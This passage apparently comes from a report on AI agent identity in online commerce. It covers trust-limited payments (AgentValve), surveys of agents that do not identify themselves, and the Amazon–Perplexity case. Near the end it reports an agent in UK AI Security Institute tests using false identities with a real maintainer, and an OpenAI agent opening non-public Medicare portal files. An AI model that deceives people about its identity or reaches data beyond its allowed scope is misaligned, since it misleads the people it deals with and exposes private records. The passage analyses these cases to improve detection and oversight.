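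Until such credentials are common, Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by who first funded them and capping each group's influence. The weaknesses of their detection method would then harm real users, because customers who bought their coins at a popular exchange might have to share a single vote with thousands of strangers.

### AgentValve and the limit on losses

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting payments instead of trying to identify fake reviewers. The system uses a network of trust like Cheng and Friedman's and assigns an amount of money to each link. An agent can pay a seller only if links with enough unused trust connect them.

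Suppose a customer's agent trusts agent A with 30 pounds, and A trusts a sock seller with 20, so the customer can pay the seller up to 20 pounds. When the customer pays 15, a smart contract sends the money and reserves 15 pounds of trust on both links in a single step. That leaves 5 pounds of unused trust between A and the seller. The customer's report determines what happens next.

| Customer's report | Reserved trust | New trust |
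|---|---|---|
| Good | Becomes available again | 15 pounds from the customer directly to the seller |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Bad | Both links lose 15 pounds permanently | None |

Reserving trust solves the problem of a thousand fakes with scores of 20 each. If honest agents trust the fraudster with 20 pounds in total, all his identities have to share that amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment,

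possible loss to honest agents ≤ total trust from honest agents to dishonest ones.

Every payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one must cross a link between the two groups, and the contract never lets two payments use the same trust at once. Extra fake identities don't add trust to those links, so they don't raise the limit.

Trust starts with agents that the designers choose as "TrustRoots" and assume are honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link of the same value from a TrustRoot, if the root's budget allows it. A seller who wants to accept 30 pounds from strangers must therefore give up 30 pounds first. This is a form of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and an honest seller has to earn it back from later sales. New buyers have an easier start because they can make their first payment through a TrustRoot, if it has enough unused trust in the seller.

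Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum payments made between January and early August 2026. Adding up to 10,000 fake identities did not change the possible loss. Two simpler rules that counted everyone's good ratings or reported payments would have allowed a loss 10,000 times as large. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the prototype works as intended.

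The test of ordinary payments is more informative. The researchers tried 100 payments, each worth at most about 12 dollars at the exchange rate they used. With the most permissive settings, AgentValve allowed 50 of them. It rejected 44 because the network didn't contain enough trust by any route, and the other 6 because of its limits on the length and number of paths. With the strictest limits, it allowed only 13. An honest agent that joined such a market could have half of its payments fail even though nobody had cheated.

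Results were far better on an artificial network of 8,192 agents, where nearly all payments succeeded when the system could combine at least two paths of up to eight links. But the researchers gave every agent six links with plenty of trust on them, and no one knows whether a real market would become that well connected.

Longer paths let a dishonest buyer destroy more trust between honest agents. He first builds trust links to honest sellers by paying them and leaving good reports. He then routes payments through honest agents and reports every sale as bad, which destroys the trust along the path. If paths can have at most H links, he can destroy up to H − 1 pounds of trust between honest agents for each pound he has paid them. The settings that allowed half of the test payments had paths of up to ten links, so he could destroy up to 9 pounds of trust for each pound paid. With paths of two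 links he could destroy only one pound, but far fewer payments went through.

A payment over a single direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. A payment routed over eight separate paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36 at the same prices, which is too much for many small purchases. Direct links may be the usual case, since 87 percent of the payments in the Ethereum data went to a seller the buyer had paid before.

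The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. A seller who delivers honestly gains more trust and can steal more later. If a customer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A longer deadline would give customers more time to notice, but it would also tie up trust for longer after each sale. A malicious buyer could exploit that by making repeated payments and never reporting on them.

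AgentValve still needs an authority to choose the TrustRoots and set their budgets. The student who built a shopping agent at home could make a first purchase through a TrustRoot. But to sell a service, the student would have to pay the fee and apply before the budget ran out. Otherwise, no customer could pay the student's agent through the system.

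## What surveys and incidents show about agent identity in use

Signatures and delegations help a shop only if the agents that visit it use them. Few of the best-known agents used them in 2025, and Amazon is still in court over one that did not identify itself.

### How many agents identify themselves

The best independent count is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which reviews what developers have documented about 30 agent products in use, including how each one behaves on the web.

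| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Signs its web requests so that a site can check them | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Supports watermarks in the media it generates | 3 |
| Uses a User-Agent string like Chrome's and a home or local internet address | 6 |
| States that its crawlers obey robots.txt, a file listing pages that bots should leave alone | 6 |
| Makes no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how it reaches websites | 16 |
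| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

Some of the 21 agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. In this part of the review, 66 percent of the entries are blank for agents sold to companies, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents. The blanks for browser agents probably matter most to a shop, because those are the agents likely to visit it. Some developers are open about wanting their agents to blend in. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

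The Index describes agents as of 2025. Signing has spread a little since, for example to OpenAI's Dots, but four of the seven products Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 did not use Web Bot Auth.

These findings don't measure the share of agent traffic that is signed. ChatGPT Agent, the one product in 30 that signs its requests, might send half of all agent requests or only 1 percent, and the signed share would vary accordingly. Registrations are no better as a guide, since few of the agents on the ERC-8004 registries listed a service.

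A large website could count its signed requests exactly, but undeclared agents are much harder to count because the site first has to recognise them. Suppose a shop gets 1,000,000 visits, 10,000 from undeclared agents and the rest from people. If its detector catches 80 percent of the agent visits but also flags 2 percent of the human ones, it will flag 8,000 agent visits and 19,800 human visits. That total is nearly three times the true number of agent visits. A small error rate can therefore produce most of a published figure for undeclared traffic.

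### Figures from companies that sell detection

Most of the available traffic figures come from companies that sell detectors. The 750 percent rise that LexisNexis Risk Solutions reported means that agent traffic grew to 8.5 times its starting level. According to Biometric Update, the company's commercial chief, Grayson Clarke, also said that agent transactions had more than doubled in the latest quarter, mainly because of personal agents. Neither figure comes with a starting level. If agents began at 1 visit in 10,000, a 750 percent rise would still leave them below 1 in 1,000, and most shops could ignore them. If they began at 2 in 100, they would now make up about 17 in 100.

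Part of the growth could also come from changes to the detector. If LexisNexis updated its software in March to recognise a popular agent, visits that had counted as human would appear as new agent traffic in April. To rule this out, the company would have to run the same version of the detector on data from the start and end of the period.

Nearly half of the agent activity that BioCatch detected in its customers' sessions took place while someone was opening an account. A report by the research firm Datos Insights, which BioCatch's announcement draws on, places the highest risk in money transfers and changes to who may receive them. Both could be right, since the most common use of an agent need not be the most dangerous. But BioCatch's share depends on which pages its customers monitor, since a bank that monitored only its sign-up form would detect agents only there.

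According to Biometric Update, the fraud-prevention company Seon claims that its product recognises 17 named agents and can identify agents that don't declare themselves. A shop can learn from the 17 names which agents it can expect to spot, but not how many others get through.

These companies see transactions at thousands of businesses, which no university group does, so their data could answer much of the question. They would need to publish the number of agent sessions, the total number of sessions, and their detectors' error rates on sessions from known sources.

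### What companies know about their own agents

A company may also be unsure which agents run on its own systems. The most quoted figure, 82%, comes from *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents* (2026), a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice. The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

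Eighty-two percent of respondents reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41 percent said this had happened several times. The headline is that 82 percent of organisations have unknown agents, but the figure doesn't show how many had them at any one time. That share could be lower, because some organisations will have found all of theirs, or higher, because organisations that never look won't find any.

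In the same survey, 68 percent said they were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents were confident and had also found an unknown agent, since the 68 percent and the 82 percent who had found one add up to 150. A company can reasonably give both answers, although the press release treats them as contradictory. A security team that installs a good scanner will discover forgotten agents, and then has grounds for thinking it can see the rest. Showing that the confidence was misplaced would require comparing each company's answer with an independent search of its systems.

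The 82 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way if the 418 respondents were a random sample. The press release doesn't describe one, so the real uncertainty is larger. For example, people who already worry about agents may be more likely to answer a survey about them.

Only 21 percent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, which means many old agents may still hold working credentials. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38 percent require a person's approval, 24 percent require a record, and just 11 percent block the action automatically.

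The survey also found that 65 percent had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. No respondent reported an absence of material harm to the business. Respondents may have counted only serious events as incidents, or the questionnaire may have led them to name a harm. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that 47 percent had experienced an incident. Because two surveys from the same organisation differ by 18 points, neither figure is a firm basis for a claim about companies in general.

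Questions that sound alike can also measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The January survey's figure for confidence was also 68 percent, but a company can have a complete list of its agents and still be unable to tell from a log entry whether an employee or the employee's agent deleted a file. In the Alliance's *Survey Finds That Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase*, carried out with the identity company Strata, only 18 percent were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. A company might know about every agent and still have no good way to give each one its own credentials.

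### Must a shopping agent declare itself?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tests whether an agent with the customer's permission also has to identify itself to the store. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told it that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

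| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity |
| March 2026 | A district court bars Comet's assistant from Amazon, and an appeals court puts the order on hold |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court overturns the order |
| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court rejects a further request from Amazon |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 1 December 2026 | The district court drops part of the amended case and lets the rest proceed |

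Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleges that Comet broke these terms by entering customers' password-protected accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. It also claims that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause its shopping agent and later broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon argues more broadly that a service that buys things for people from other businesses should operate openly and accept it when those businesses refuse. Its spokesperson compares this to how delivery apps deal with restaurants.

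Perplexity responds that internet users have the right to choose their own AI, and that Comet's assistant acts for them. It accuses Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising revenue, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see advertisements (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users operate the tool and that Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's computers.

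Both companies have a plausible case. A shop needs an agent's name to investigate fraud or trace a fault, but it can also use the name to shut out a competitor. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it at once, even for customers who had asked it to shop. An agent that kept to the public pages couldn't have placed an order from a customer's account. A developer that expects a ban for identifying its agent has a strong commercial reason to keep it anonymous, and better signatures won't remove that reason.

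In March, district judge Maxine Chesney accepted that Comet had the customer's permission but found strong evidence that it lacked Amazon's. This distinction is close to Chaffer's division between the customer's delegation and the platform's permission. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Amazon was likely to succeed. A week later, the appeals court paused her order, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

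In August the appeals court decided the matter on a narrower point. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main United States law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's site and that the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals merely for using an AI browser.

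The court left open whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation and whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the law requires, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not approve of an agent posing as Chrome. In a footnote, it noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a contract. Such claims can succeed, as in a case cited by Ropes & Gray. The company hiQ won an appeal under the hacking law over its scraping of LinkedIn, but later accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

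The reasoning may also encourage developers to build agents that are harder to identify. An agent that contacts the shop from its operator's own servers is more likely to count as accessing the shop's computers than one that works through the customer's browser. But an agent in the customer's browser looks most like the customer, and OpenAI's Dots, for instance, signs its requests only when it runs in the cloud. A developer who wanted to reduce both the legal risk and the chance of being blocked would therefore move the agent onto the customer's computer.

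In September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint to rely more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, on 1 December, removed some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether a shopping agent must declare itself.

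To enforce its policy, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see people's passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice about an unauthorised agent, so Amazon must have had some way of recognising Muse without a declaration, though Constantin doesn't explain how. The episode suggests that a large shop can detect at least some visits from a well-known agent that doesn't identify itself, although Cloudflare's free controls stopped only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

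### False identities in a security test

In 2026 an agent in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, used false identities with a real software maintainer. The maintainer, who looks after a program and decides which proposed changes to accept, was the relying party, and the names the agent gave were worthless as evidence of who it was.

We can only infer what better evidence of identity would have changed. Requiring every contributor to sign their messages would probably not have helped much, since anyone can create a new key for each name. Having the institute's harness automatically sign everything the agent sent, with a key the model couldn't access, would have been more useful. All the names would then have led to the same operator, whatever the agent claimed about itself. But many maintainers work through a code-hosting website, which would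 receive the signature on a web request and have to pass the information on to them.

A personhood credential might have limited the agent to one identity or none, but not if the agent could use several real people's credentials.

The maintainer could hardly have built a behavioural baseline from a few messages sent under new names. The institute was better placed because it could have recorded every tool call. For example, if the agent opened an account under an invented name, a rule against that action would have been more reliable than a statistical comparison with the agent's past behaviour.

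A reputation score would have shown that the names had no history, but the same is true of any honest newcomer.

### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, more than a month later, and told the government in September, more than two months after the incident.

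A signature could have shortened this delay. If the agent had signed its requests with a key tied to OpenAI, the portal's operators could have learned in June, by checking their records, whose software had opened the files. After OpenAI's warning, they could also have searched the records for other requests signed with the same key. The signature would not have protected the files, though, because signing a request doesn't limit what an agent may open.

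A delegation credential could have prevented the access only if the portal had required one for those files and refused requests outside its terms. This ordinary access control would also have stopped a curious person. Even if the agent had held a valid delegation from a Medicare member, the portal would still have needed a rule limiting the agent to that member's records.

Baselines of expected behavior might have raised an alarm at either the portal or OpenAI. The portal's operators could have noticed requests for files that the public never normally opens. OpenAI could have compared the agent's actions with its assigned task and asked why it was on a health portal. However, either alarm could easily have been lost among false ones.

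A trust score would probably have been the least useful of these methods, because it could not have fallen until someone noticed what the agent had done, which was August at the earliest on these dates. Any other websites that relied on the same score would have trusted the agent for at least another month.

Neither incident shows how often agents cause harm. The institute tests agents partly to find bad behaviour, so one case from its tests doesn't show how often agents use false names in ordinary work. The Medicare case became known because OpenAI found and reported it, and any count would miss cases that nobody has found.

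The incidents also include no comparison with a similar system that had better identification. A large shop could make one by randomly choosing which agent sessions must present a credential and then counting the fraudulent orders in each group. If one session in 10,000 normally led to a fraudulent order and credentials halved that rate, the shop would need roughly 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would also have to count the agents that left when asked for a credential, since fraud might fall only because the fraudsters had moved to another shop.
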